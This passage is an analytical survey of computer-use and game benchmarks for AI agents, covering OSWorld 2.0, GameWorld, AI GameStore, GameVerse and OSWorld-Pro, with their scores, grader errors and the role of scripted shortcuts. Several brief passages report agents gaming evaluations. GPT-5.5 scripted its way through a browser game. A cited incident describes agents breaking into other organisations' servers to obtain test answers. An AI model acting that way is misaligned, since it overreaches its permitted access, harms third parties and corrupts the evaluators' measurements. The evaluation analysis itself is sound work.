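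According to the lab, the agents' main problems were forgetting constraints in the instructions, missing messages that arrived during the work, guessing when they should have asked, and submitting results without checking them properly. Clicking and writing code were lesser problems. Yuan described agents that read a number in the first few steps and had forgotten it by step 300.

The labels on individual runs partly support this view. In 84% of Opus 4.7's runs, the final result was plausible but wrong in some detail, and in 80% the agent stopped too early or wrongly declared the task finished. But trouble reading the screen or locating things on it was also common, appearing in 46% of Opus's runs. The figure for GPT-5.5 was only 20%, perhaps because it worked mostly through code and files. One run could have several labels, and a label doesn't establish what caused the failure.

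XLANG Lab also concludes that agents were weakest when they had to recover or keep track of hidden state, meaning information that neither the instruction nor the current screen provides. The evidence for this is mixed. The lab based its conclusion on examining individual runs and judging whether a particular difficulty had stopped the agent, but the ordinary scores don't show the same pattern. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4% on tasks that required it to infer unstated information and 52.5% on those with many items to track, both slightly above its overall average. It did worse at following tutorials (43.2%) and at precise visual work (43.9%). The lab warns that these scores mix different causes of failure, because an agent may fail before it reaches the relevant difficulty. Even so, if hidden state were the main obstacle, scores on those tasks should be below average.

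Agents also put little effort into repairing their mistakes. The lab divided each run into windows of five steps and classified what the agent was doing in each. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of the budget for every model. Verification was a separate category and made up 9.8% of the windows, but when agents noticed a problem, they often didn't change what they did next. They left at least four tasks in five with something wrong, so a lack of mistakes doesn't explain the low repair figure.

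### Scores since June 2026

The 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and the 65.7% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol are partial scores. The newest results, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, are too. Only some of the later reports include a binary score.

| Source and version of the tasks | Model | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI leaderboard, late 2026 | Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
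| | Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| | Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Anthropic, September 2026, August tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| OpenAI, September 2026, August tasks that work offline | GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | not given | 70.2% |
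| | GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 65.7% |
| Anthropic, November 2026, OSWorld 2.1 tasks that work offline | Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 89.3% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | not given | 87.2% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | not given | 83.5% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | not given | 81.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | not given | 79.5% |

XLANG Lab advises comparing scores only within one official release, because it keeps correcting the tasks, websites and graders. In the table, Astra's partial score is 6.9 points higher in Anthropic's November comparison than in OpenAI's own report, so a new version or a different test set-up can change a score as much as a new model does. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists two results for Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting, 13 points apart on the binary measure, with no explanation for the gap.

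The figures for Fable 5.1 are also uncertain. Anthropic's September scores appear in a comparison by Vellum, an AI software company. OpenAI notes that Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. Snorkel AI's account of Yuan's talk puts Fable 5.1's binary score above 45%, but Anthropic reports 41.7%. Snorkel AI also says that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on certain tasks because Anthropic's safeguards intervened, so both scores may understate what the models can do.

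Comparisons within a single test are safer, and they show steady gains. In Anthropic's September test, the binary score rose from 36.1% for Fable 5 to 41.7% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also lists computer use among the areas with the largest gains. The share of partial credit missed then fell by about a third, from 16.5% for Fable 5.1 to 10.7% for Fable 5.2. Agents have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with roughly 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

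The strongest support for XLANG Lab's argument comes from two models that scored almost the same on the first OSWorld, Opus 4.8 with 83.5% and Opus 5 with 83.4%. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in full, while Opus 5 completed between 31% and 44%, depending on the test. The scores on short tasks therefore didn't reflect a large improvement on long ones. The gap between the two benchmarks shrank from about 63 points for Opus 4.8 to between 39 and 52 for Opus 5, though the real reduction was smaller if the later tasks were easier.

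Fable 5.2 has probably closed more of the gap, but Anthropic gives no binary score for the model, and its partial score of 89.3% doesn't show what share of the tasks it completed. On tasks they failed to complete, Opus 4.8 averaged 43% and Opus 5 averaged about 60% in its higher leaderboard entry. If Fable 5.2 averaged between 60% and 80% on such tasks, it completed roughly 47% to 73% of the suite.

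XLANG Lab's results give human times but no human score, so how this compares with people is unknown. The students who took the first OSWorld failed 28% of its tasks, which typically took two minutes. Skilled workers might well miss at least one of 27 checkpoints in an afternoon's work. The low binary scores show that agents often fail to finish long jobs without an error, but not that they fail more often than people.

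### Changing facts and moving screens

OSWorld 2.0 also includes two kinds of change that were rare in earlier desktop suites. One kind, found in ten tasks, is a change in the facts while the agent works. In one of these tasks, an accountant asks the agent to fill in purchase orders according to rules that a manager has posted in a chat channel. New messages then allow an exception for one camera, raise the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and replace the approved supplier. The agent has to notice the messages, work out which orders they affect and correct them, but it doesn't have to react within seconds. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the form, while Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed one of the approvals.

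In six other tasks, the screen changes between the agent's screenshot and its next action. In one, a pop-up drifts across a hotel booking site. The agent correctly locates the Close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the pop-up moves while the agent thinks. XLANG Lab describes some of these tasks as structurally impossible for agents that work from single screenshots. Opus 4.7 still got past the pop-up in one run, but the lab counts workarounds as successes.

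GPT-5.5 completed three of the six, a higher rate than in any of the lab's other categories. But it passed one, the dinosaur-jumping game built into Chrome, by adding a script to the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. Six tasks that allow such shortcuts are weak evidence of how well agents cope with a moving screen. Task length doesn't explain the difficulty either, since a person can close the pop-up in a second or two, and agents also fail at short games.

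## The view that desktop tasks leave out continuous interaction

Researchers who test agents on video games argue that desktop suites leave out continuous interaction, and that longer office tasks would not add it. An agent doing an office task can read the screen, plan, act and check the result one step at a time, but an agent playing a game has to do all of this at once, often with only a moment to recover from a mistake. In the notation above, they expect *q* to be far below *p* for interactive tasks, even short ones.

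*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with Flappy Bird, in which the player taps a key to fly a bird between pipes. Successive screenshots look almost identical, yet the right action switches between tapping and waiting, and a slightly early or late tap can ruin the attempt. Clicking half a second later makes no difference in the slide task from OSWorld.

Early scores on video games were very low. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models could finish ten popular games, including Doom II and the first Civilization, using only the screen image and a short description of the aims and controls. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark. It completed 1.6% of a smaller set of games that paused while it chose its next action, so slowness was not the only problem. Agents got no credit before a game's first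 checkpoint, and Gemini reached a checkpoint in only one game. The same model had completed Pokémon Blue in a separate project, but with hints and purpose-built navigation tools. When nearly every score is zero, the results can't show much about what agents lack. Later game benchmarks used shorter tasks and gave more partial credit.

### How GameWorld tests agents

GameWorld, released in April 2026, has 170 tasks, five for each of 34 browser games. At each step, the harness pauses the game and sends the model a screenshot, the rules, the controls and the task. The model can take as long as it needs to return one action, such as pressing the right arrow key. The game then runs while the harness carries out the action, usually for 200 to 500 milliseconds.

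Each task allows 100 actions, or roughly 20 to 50 seconds of play, so the tasks are much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0. If the character dies, the game restarts and the agent continues with its remaining actions.

Ouyang and colleagues added a script to every game that reports variables such as the score, the character's position and the number of lives. The grader reads these variables directly instead of judging a picture of the screen, which leaves less room for the grading errors that affect some desktop suites. It calculates how far the agent got as

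progress = (best score − starting score) / (target score − starting score),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. In one run of a Minecraft-like game, for example, the agent gathered 90% of the required material before its actions ran out. It earned 0.9 for progress but did not complete the task.

The study tested 13 models in 18 combinations of model and interface. Eight of these combinations were computer-use agents, which sent key presses and mouse actions. The other ten chose from a list of named commands, such as "jump" or "move left", which software converted into the matching key presses.

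### GameWorld's results

The 18 combinations completed between 12.4% and 21.2% of the tasks, while a novice player completed 55.3% and an expert 77.1%. The agents' average progress was between 30.6% and 41.9%, compared with 64.1% for the novice and 82.6% for the expert. The agents therefore often got partway to a goal without reaching it.

| Genre (number of games) | Examples | Best agent in the genre | Claude Sonnet 4.6, keyboard and mouse | Novice | Expert |
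|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade (7) | Pac-Man, Breakout | 11.4% | 8.6% | 45.7% | 65.7% |
| Platformer (8) | Mario Game, Doodle Jump | 25.0% | 22.5% | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| Puzzle (7) | 2048, Minesweeper, Wordle | 28.6% | 20.0% | 51.4% | 68.6% |
| Runner (8) | Chrome's dinosaur game, Temple Run 2 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Simulation (4) | Monkey Mart, a Minecraft clone | 15.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% | 85.0% |
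| All 34 games | | 21.2% | 19.4% | 55.3% | 77.1% |

Agents came closest to people in the runner games, in which a character races forward and the player dodges obstacles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed half as many of these tasks as the novice. Runner games normally require quick reflexes, but freezing the game removes that need, which may be why they were the easiest for agents. Simulation games depend less on reflexes and more on planning. In Monkey Mart, for instance, the player harvests goods, stocks shelves and serves customers. Sonnet completed two of the 20 simulation tasks, compared with 12 for the novice.

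Ouyang and colleagues also regrouped the games by the main skill each requires. Agents made the most progress in games of strategy and fixed rules, such as 2048, and in fast reactive games. They did badly in open-ended games, such as Monkey Mart, and in the group meant to be simplest, where the player needs little more than a well-timed click or key press. In Stack, for example, the player drops a moving block onto a tower. The games were paused while the agents thought, so slow responses can't explain the poor results in this group. The agents may have misjudged the moment, or the fixed length of each action may have kept them from pressing the key at the right time.

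The computer-use agents had little trouble sending valid commands. At most 0.4% of any agent's actions were invalid, and Sonnet did only slightly better with named commands (20.6%) than with the keyboard and mouse. More memory did not help much either. One of Alibaba's Qwen models made average progress of 30.3% with the keyboard and mouse when it saw none of its earlier steps, and 28.7% when it saw the last two.

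The human scores come from only two people, both postgraduate students in computer science. The novice had never seen the games or tasks, while the expert had studied the rules and practised the controls. Both had the same limit of 100 clicks or key presses per task. The researchers ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of two Qwen models in both interfaces to check how much the agents' scores vary by chance. The standard deviation of the success rate was between 0.7 and 1.4 points, far too small to explain the 34-point gap between the best agent and the novice. They did not check the human scores in this way, and another novice might have done considerably better or worse.

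### The live version

GameWorld-RT, the live version, keeps the game running while the model thinks. Only the two Qwen models were tested on it. With the keyboard and mouse, the larger one needed 6.2 seconds per step and completed 17.1% of the tasks, and the smaller one needed 2.4 seconds and completed 15.6%.

Both models did better than in the frozen version, where they completed 14.1% and 12.9%. But at 6.2 seconds per step, 100 steps give the larger model more than ten minutes of play, compared with less than a minute in the frozen version, and it can score points or recover from a failure in that time. Ouyang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two versions, and the higher live scores don't show that thinking time is harmless. In the live version, the faster model had no advantage over the slower one, so speed alone is not enough to do well.

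### One model on both benchmarks

Claude Sonnet 4.6 allows a direct comparison between desktop tasks and games. Anthropic released it on 17 February 2026. It scored 72.5% on OSWorld-Verified, almost exactly the human baseline, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Anthropic's launch post said early users were seeing human-level ability in tasks such as navigating a complex spreadsheet, though the model still lagged behind the most skilled people.

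On GameWorld, the same model completed 33 of the 170 tasks with the keyboard and mouse, while the novice completed 94. The model therefore scored about 35% of the human score on GameWorld, compared with about 100% on the other benchmark. Dividing by the human score partly corrects for the possibility that the games are harder for everyone. The two human groups were also similar in that both consisted of computer-science students who were new to the tasks.

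Some of the comparison's weaknesses matter less than others. The human OSWorld score is for the uncorrected tasks, but if people scored 85% on the current ones, Sonnet would be at 85% of the human level on the desktop, still more than twice its relative score on games. The novice's score is less certain because it comes from one person, but a second novice would have to complete 61 fewer tasks than the first to bring the human score down to Sonnet's.

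GameWorld's rule of one action per response is harder to assess. On a desktop, this rule only makes an agent take more time and steps. In a game, a person can adjust a movement halfway through, or hold one key while tapping another at the right moment. GameWorld's agents could press several keys together, but they could not plan a sequence such as running for half a second and then jumping. With more flexible controls, Sonnet might have scored higher.

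The models are also old by now. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) discusses GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 but still lists GameWorld's original 18 combinations, and there appear to be no published GameWorld scores for newer models. Today's best models would probably do better, as they do on OSWorld 2.0. The comparison is good evidence that in early 2026, human-level performance on short desktop tasks did not imply human-level performance in games, but it doesn't show the size of the gap in December.

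### AI GameStore

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, compared models with a much larger group of people. To find games that people choose to play, the researchers started with the top charts of Apple's App Store in 15 countries and popular independent games on the computer game store Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used a language model to select those a person could play within a few minutes without specialist knowledge, such as the rules of poker, which left 100 games.

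Copyright and technical differences made it impractical to test agents on the original games. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each game from a description, automated tests checked for bugs, and a person played it and asked for changes. Each game took about half an hour to make. Participants who compared clips of the new games with the originals rated the similarity of their mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. Only ten games are public, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the test.

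The researchers recruited 106 people online, and each played ten games for two minutes each, with about 11 people playing each game. The seven models also got two minutes of play, but the game paused after every second. During each pause, the model received recent screenshots and its own notes, then chose which keys to press in each of the next five 0.2-second intervals. The agents could therefore plan a short sequence of movements, unlike in GameWorld.

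Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100 and took the geometric mean of each model's scores across the games. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored about 8, and the weakest about 5. The models also took at least 12 times as long as people because of the pauses.

The score of 8 is a geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to near-zero scores, so it doesn't mean that the models typically earned 8% of a person's points. On 30% to 40% of the games they made almost no progress, scoring below 1% of the human median. On most of the others they reached 10% to 30%, and on a few easy games they beat the median player. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 26 on another 65 would have a geometric mean of about 8 but an ordinary average of 17. The gap between the models and people is large on either measure, but it varied more from game to game than the headline score suggests.

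There is some evidence that games are difficult for models because they require several abilities together. Three annotators rated how much each game demanded of seven abilities, including planning, memory and physical reasoning. Models came close to people only in games that relied heavily on a single ability, and their scores fell as the number of abilities rose. The scores are relative to people's, so the drop isn't just because complicated games are hard for everyone. The researchers also identify memory, planning and learning hidden rules as the models' main weaknesses, but the evidence on memory is thin because the games' average rating for it was only 0.2 out of 5.

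### Games as a test of general ability

Ying and colleagues' broader argument for using games is that people throughout history have invented them partly to practise for the demands of real life, and that games reproduce those demands in miniature. A strategy game exercises planning under conflict, for example, and a role-playing game may exercise social judgement. Their term for all the games that people could design and enjoy is the "Multiverse of Human Games". In their view, an agent that could learn any of these games as well as a typical person, given the same practice, would have the abilities that people need to get by in the world.

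Others make similar claims about narrower sets of games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that its puzzle games make the same demands on agents as real-world tasks. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents chess as a test of strategic reasoning, adaptation and long-term planning.

An agent that could quickly learn any game would be hard to dismiss as a narrow specialist, but one that fails at casual phone games may still be excellent at a particular job. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that their 100 games are a small and unusual part of the range of games the argument is about. They excluded long games and games that need specialist knowledge, while much professional work takes a long time and requires such knowledge.

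### GameVerse and learning from mistakes

*GameVerse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improve after studying what went wrong, which neither GameWorld nor AI GameStore did. The study used 15 well-known games, tested seven models, most from 2025 or earlier, and recruited 37 people, some new to the games and some experienced. For eight games, it used the game's own score or result. For the other seven, a language model compared a video of the attempt with milestones from an expert's walkthrough, and people checked the results.

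These are the scores out of 100 on first attempts with the keyboard and mouse:

| Game | Type | Best of seven models | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Turn-based | 92.3 | 85.1 |
| Baba Is You | Turn-based | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| 2048 | Turn-based | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| Maze | Turn-based | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Angry Birds | Turn-based | 41.6 | 46.4 |
| Slay the Spire | Turn-based | 39.6 | 34.2 |
| Ace Attorney | Turn-based, open-ended | 37.2 | 77.4 |
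| Civilization VI | Turn-based, open-ended | 22.2 | 54.1 |
| Scene Investigators | Turn-based, open-ended | 8.3 | 70.4 |
| Snake | Real-time | 42.6 | 93.2 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | Real-time | 51.1 | 89.3 |
| Forza Horizon 5 | Real-time | 5.4 | 73.9 |
| Mini Metro | Real-time, open-ended | 14.6 | 91.2 |
| Genshin Impact | Real-time, open-ended | 14.3 | 63.3 |
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | Real-time, open-ended | 10.0 | 58.4 |

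Picking the best of seven models for each game makes the models look somewhat better than they are. The best model was within five points of the novices or ahead of them in the first six games, but at least 30 points behind in the other nine, including three that give the player time to think.

After a first attempt, each model watched a recording of its failure and an expert's video, wrote down what it had learned and tried again. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by an average of 6.5 points across the 15 games. Novices who did the same gained about 20 points, although they had less room to improve. In the card game Slay the Spire, the novices went from 34.2 to 81.3, while Gemini went from 4.4 to 7.9. A model sometimes wrote down the right lesson and then failed to apply it. Learning from a failed attempt would also matter in unfamiliar office software, but a desktop suite that scores each task separately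 doesn't measure this skill.

Zhang and colleagues also found that some of the difficulty came from the controls. Across four games, four models averaged 33.5 points with the keyboard and mouse and 50.5 with named commands. In Angry Birds, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 32.7 to 64.2, well above the novices' 46.2. GameWorld found almost no such difference for Sonnet, possibly because many of its games need only a few keys, whereas launching a bird requires dragging the mouse exactly the right distance at exactly the right angle.

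### Are games a fair yardstick?

One objection to this view is that most computer work doesn't require quick reactions. When Anthropic explains why computer use matters, it points to old and specialised business software, and its examples of success are spreadsheets and web forms. All of these wait for input, so an agent that enters a company's invoices doesn't need to be able to play a game like Mario.

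Games may also favour people by design. Zhang and colleagues note that developers designed the games in VideoGameBench to suit how people perceive and learn. Developers presumably change or abandon games that people can't pick up, and a game that most players find baffling is unlikely to reach the App Store charts. A model could therefore do worse than people at games because it lacks human intuitions about space and movement, without being less able in general. Office software is made for people too, but it relies more on text and labelled buttons, which suit language models.

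Defenders of game benchmarks reply that slow reflexes are not the main cause of the gap. GameWorld paused the game during every decision, so agents didn't need quick reflexes, yet the best one completed only about a fifth of the tasks. In the puzzle games, the best agent completed 28.6% and the novice 51.4%, though that category includes Tetris and Stack, which are not turn-based, as well as Minesweeper and Wordle. In AI GameStore, models did about as badly in games that needed little timing or coordination as they did overall, and Ying and colleagues conclude that slow reactions were not the main cause. The open-ended turn-based games in GameVerse also support this view. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero in Civilization VI, which gives players unlimited time.

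This reply is convincing for the models those studies tested, and it shifts the dispute to why agents fail at games. An agent that fails at Civilization because it loses track of a plan could have the same problem in a long accounting job. Few employers need to care if it fails at Flappy Bird because it misjudges an opening by a few pixels. A single average over many games mixes both kinds of failure, so it can't show how much of the gap matters for work.

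More recent evidence suggests that the gap has closed in at least one slow game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game in which the player explores a wilderness by building and playing a deck of cards. The test covers a part of the game that has 21 objectives and takes experienced players two to four hours. At first, Epoch AI found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored far below an expert's score of 20 and did not improve with practice. In July and August 2026, it recruited 15 people, 13 of whom stayed in the study. Each person played up to ten times and was scored on the better of their last two playthroughs.

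After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI reported that frontier models scored higher on average than the median person and occasionally matched the best. Part of Astra's initial jump in score came from a card that let it skip much of the game's planning. The best human player had also used this card. Epoch AI has since banned it and now publishes Astra's score without it.

The people in this study came from the benchmark makers' networks, so they may not be typical players. More importantly, agents play through text commands and need very little spatial reasoning, so the game tests planning and learning more than computer use. This result and Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 make it unsafe to assume that current models still fail at turn-based games in general. The result is much weaker evidence about games like Monkey Mart or Forza Horizon 5, where the player has to plan while the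 picture keeps changing.

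## Are the desktop scores earned by using the interface?

The three views differ on which tasks matter, but under all of them a high OSWorld score is evidence that an agent can work with a screen, mouse and keyboard. OSWorld's graders check only the final state, so an agent could earn a high score while making little use of the interface. The score could also be wrong if graders pass work the agent did not do.

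### Tasks an agent can do with code

Epoch AI examined how often code could replace clicking. One of its two reviewers judged, for all 361 tasks, whether an agent could do the task entirely in a terminal (a window for typing commands to the operating system), whether scripts could replace much of the intended clicking, and whether the task had a serious error. The other reviewer gave a second opinion on a random sample. The published percentages count only the judgements both reviewers agreed on.

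About 15% of the tasks can be done with only a terminal. Some explicitly require one, such as force-quitting a frozen word processor from the command line. Others leave the method open, such as installing a VS Code extension, which an agent can do through the menus or with a single typed command.

In a further 30% of tasks, the makers expected the agent to use the GUI, but scripts can do much of the work. One task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. The agent still has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a short Python script can then fill the cells. Some agents do work this way. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages for handling tables when asked to collect contact details from several documents, even though its harness had no separate tool for running code. The reviewers did not count how often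 this happened.

OSWorld includes terminal tasks as part of a broad test of computer use, and many Linux users would consider that fair. But it makes a higher score harder to interpret, because a model may have improved at writing commands and not at operating windows and menus.

### How much shortcuts can explain

Together, the two groups make up about 45% of the suite, or 162 tasks. The other 199 tasks need substantial use of the GUI. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, so it passed about 310 tasks. Even if it passed all 162 scriptable tasks, it must have passed at least 148 of the other 199, or about 74%.

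The same calculation works for any agent. If *s* is its score and *c* is the share of tasks that code can largely complete, its success rate on the remaining tasks is at least

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

or zero if *s* is smaller than *c*. The table applies this to scores from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4 had a budget of 50 steps and the others had 100.

| Model | Score | Tasks passed | Fewest it can have passed of the 199 GUI tasks |
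|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 158 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 227 | 65 (33%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 260 | 98 (49%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 301 | 139 (70%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 310 | 148 (74%) |

Shortcuts therefore can't fully account for the best current scores, though they could account for all of Claude Sonnet 4's score in July 2025. These figures are only minimums. An agent that scored 86% overall and did equally well on both kinds of task would pass 86% of the GUI tasks.

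The calculation treats the score as the share of tasks passed in full, which is nearly true. It also uses rounded percentages, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Fable 5's minimum would be 72% if code could largely complete half the suite, and 65% if it could largely complete 60%.

It matters more whether Fable 5 earned its passes on the 199 tasks by using the interface. The suite includes about 30 impossible tasks, which an agent passes by answering FAIL, and about 36 with serious errors. Even if all 66 were among the 199 and Fable 5 got credit for every one without using the interface properly, it would have passed 82 of the remaining 133 tasks, or 62%.

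The least certain assumption is that the 199 tasks need the GUI. Epoch AI's reviewers did their audit when the best agents scored almost 70%, and newer models may find scripts that the reviewers didn't think of. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that switched Chrome to Korean with typed commands instead of the settings menu. Still, code alone could explain a score of 86% only if it worked on 86% of the tasks, nearly twice the share that Epoch AI found didn't need the GUI.

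### Agents without a separate code tool

The leaderboard provides another check, because it records whether each system could run code directly or read an accessibility tree. One category covers single models that could do neither. It includes general models, which can also hold conversations and write programs, and specialised models trained only to operate computers. It excludes agentic frameworks, which Xie and colleagues define as structured workflows built from one or more models.

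In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led this category with 86.0%. Claude Opus 5 followed with 83.4%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with 80.7% and Holo3, a specialised model from H Company, with 80.4%. The best system of any kind was a framework that could run code, which scored 90.2%, only about four points more than Fable 5.

The gap was much larger a year earlier. In August 2025, CoACT-1, a framework with a code tool, scored 60.8%, while the best model in the restricted category, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 43.9%. The code tool was probably not the only reason for the gap, since another framework, Agent S2.5, scored 56.0% without one.

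Frameworks with a code tool don't always score higher than those without one, even when they use the same model. With Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 steps, one framework without a code tool scored 67.1%, and three with code tools scored 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3% with one attempt per task. These frameworks also differed in other ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the code tool.

Even in the restricted category, agents can run code by opening a terminal on the screen and typing commands, as Claude Sonnet 4 probably did to install its packages. The 86.0% is therefore not purely a measure of clicking, and the minimum of 74% on GUI tasks is the safer figure. The Artificial Analysis office tests are cleaner evidence that the leading models can work through the interface, because they withheld the files and gave agents only browser tools, but they cover only three programs.

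### Errors that raise or lower scores

Some of the 10% of tasks in which Epoch AI found serious errors are too easy to pass, such as the spreadsheet task where any lower zoom level is accepted. In others, good work can fail. In one, a user asks for cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader also requires pickup and drop-off at noon, which the user never mentioned. In another, the reference answer for a median price is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27.

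About 10% of tasks, not necessarily the same ones, depend on live websites. The grader for a New York hotel search looks for items at exact positions in the code of a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign could make the task impossible to pass. For the corrected release, XLANG Lab replaced some websites that blocked automated visitors and changed many graders to check the page's address, which changes less often than its layout.

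XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 hours checking tasks before the original release, but agents still found valid solutions that its graders rejected. One task was to join two data files, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with the second file's header row. Another was to change the VS Code background, which the lab had marked as impossible until an agent did it with an extension. The lab responded mainly by accepting more answers. These errors lower scores, sometimes because an agent found a solution the task's makers had missed.

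The audit of 150 failed runs in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, by Dong, Ma and colleagues, gives an idea of how common wrongful failures are:

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Grader rejected valid work | Task was broken | Share of verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
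| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The type of error depended on the benchmark. WebArena compared answers with fixed text, so it rejected some correct ones. AssistantBench sent agents to the open web, where they met broken search engines and tests meant to keep out bots. In OSWorld, most errors came from graders that didn't recognize alternative solutions, but one task required agents to report the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

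Two AI models labelled each run from its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. It was sometimes hard to decide whether a failure was deserved. Across these 104 runs, the share of verdicts called wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The OSWorld sample is also small, so a standard 95% interval for its error rate is wide, from about 10% to 29%.

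Cui and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 361 OSWorld tasks with a budget of 50 steps, and it scored 55.9%. Unlike Dong and colleagues, who did not examine passes, they checked every run that the graders had passed, and they found no false passes. Two annotators then reviewed the failures. One found 37 that should have passed and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. In one of these runs, the agent had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. It saved the file as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the grader accepted only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg".

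Adding those 34 tasks raises the score from 55.9% to about 65%. In the notation above, *s* − *p* was about −9 percentage points, so the reported score understated the share of tasks the agent completed. The annotators counted work done by script as valid, so this correction doesn't show how much of the work was done through the interface.

A lax grader gives no undeserved credit if the agent does the job properly. In the zoom task, an agent that zooms out to a readable size deserves its pass, even though the grader would also have accepted 10%. This may be why the audit found no false passes even though some of the suite's graders are lax. Zero false passes among roughly 200 is good evidence that the audited model rarely got undeserved credit, since a true rate above about 1.5% would probably have produced at least one.

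This evidence is weaker for later models. Wang and colleagues warn that stronger agents will also be better at reaching the right final state by illegitimate means. They cite a security incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' servers to get the answers to a test. OSWorld's tasks and solutions are public, so an agent with internet access could in principle download a finished file, but Epoch AI knew of no case where one had.

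If about 36 tasks have serious errors, about 325 are sound. The openJiuwen agent scored 93.5%, or about 338 tasks, so it must have passed at least about a dozen faulty ones, unless XLANG Lab had repaired them by then. The agent may have guessed what an ambiguous request meant or benefited from a lax grader. As agents approach a perfect score, there are fewer failures that could be grading errors, and undeserved passes become a larger concern.

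### What OSWorld-Pro measures

A benchmark can also check what an agent does along the way. OSWorld-Pro, which researchers at the chip company NVIDIA released in September 2026, divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals. One task is to prepare a quarterly business review on Oracle Linux, a less common version of Linux. The review consists of a spreadsheet with a chart, a written report and a presentation of at least five slides. The task's 13 subgoals include creating the workbook, adding totals and inserting the chart, and later subgoals depend on earlier ones.

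Human annotators labelled every step of a recorded run for each task, making 67,264 labels in all. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether it was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours. Repeating this for every new model would be too expensive, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the models' runs from their screenshots, actions and written reasoning. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every subgoal that the annotators considered possible.

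Wang and colleagues take Claude Opus 5's lower score on OSWorld-Pro, 75.7% against 83.4% on OSWorld, as a sign that the new benchmark is harder. The gap doesn't mean that 7.7 points of the OSWorld score were undeserved, because the two tests differ in both tasks and scoring. OSWorld-Pro's tasks are longer and involve more programs, and 79 of them use other versions of Linux or other desktop layouts. OSWorld's check of the final state can find a wrong value in a file, while OSWorld-Pro's judge follows the whole run but may miss an error that never appears on the screen.

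The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the annotators on whether the agent completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, while a second person agreed with them 95.6% of the time. With an average of 9.2 subgoals per task, a 5.9% error rate would affect more than 40% of tasks if the errors were independent. The errors probably cluster, and many wouldn't change the verdict on the whole task, but they could account for part of a 7.7-point difference. For the same reason, the two-point gap between Opus 5 and the top model, Claude Opus 4.8, is weak evidence of a real difference.

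The labels on single steps are more useful for judging whether agents can operate the interface:

| Model | Tasks with every possible subgoal completed | Clicks that made progress | Drags and pointer movements that made progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% |
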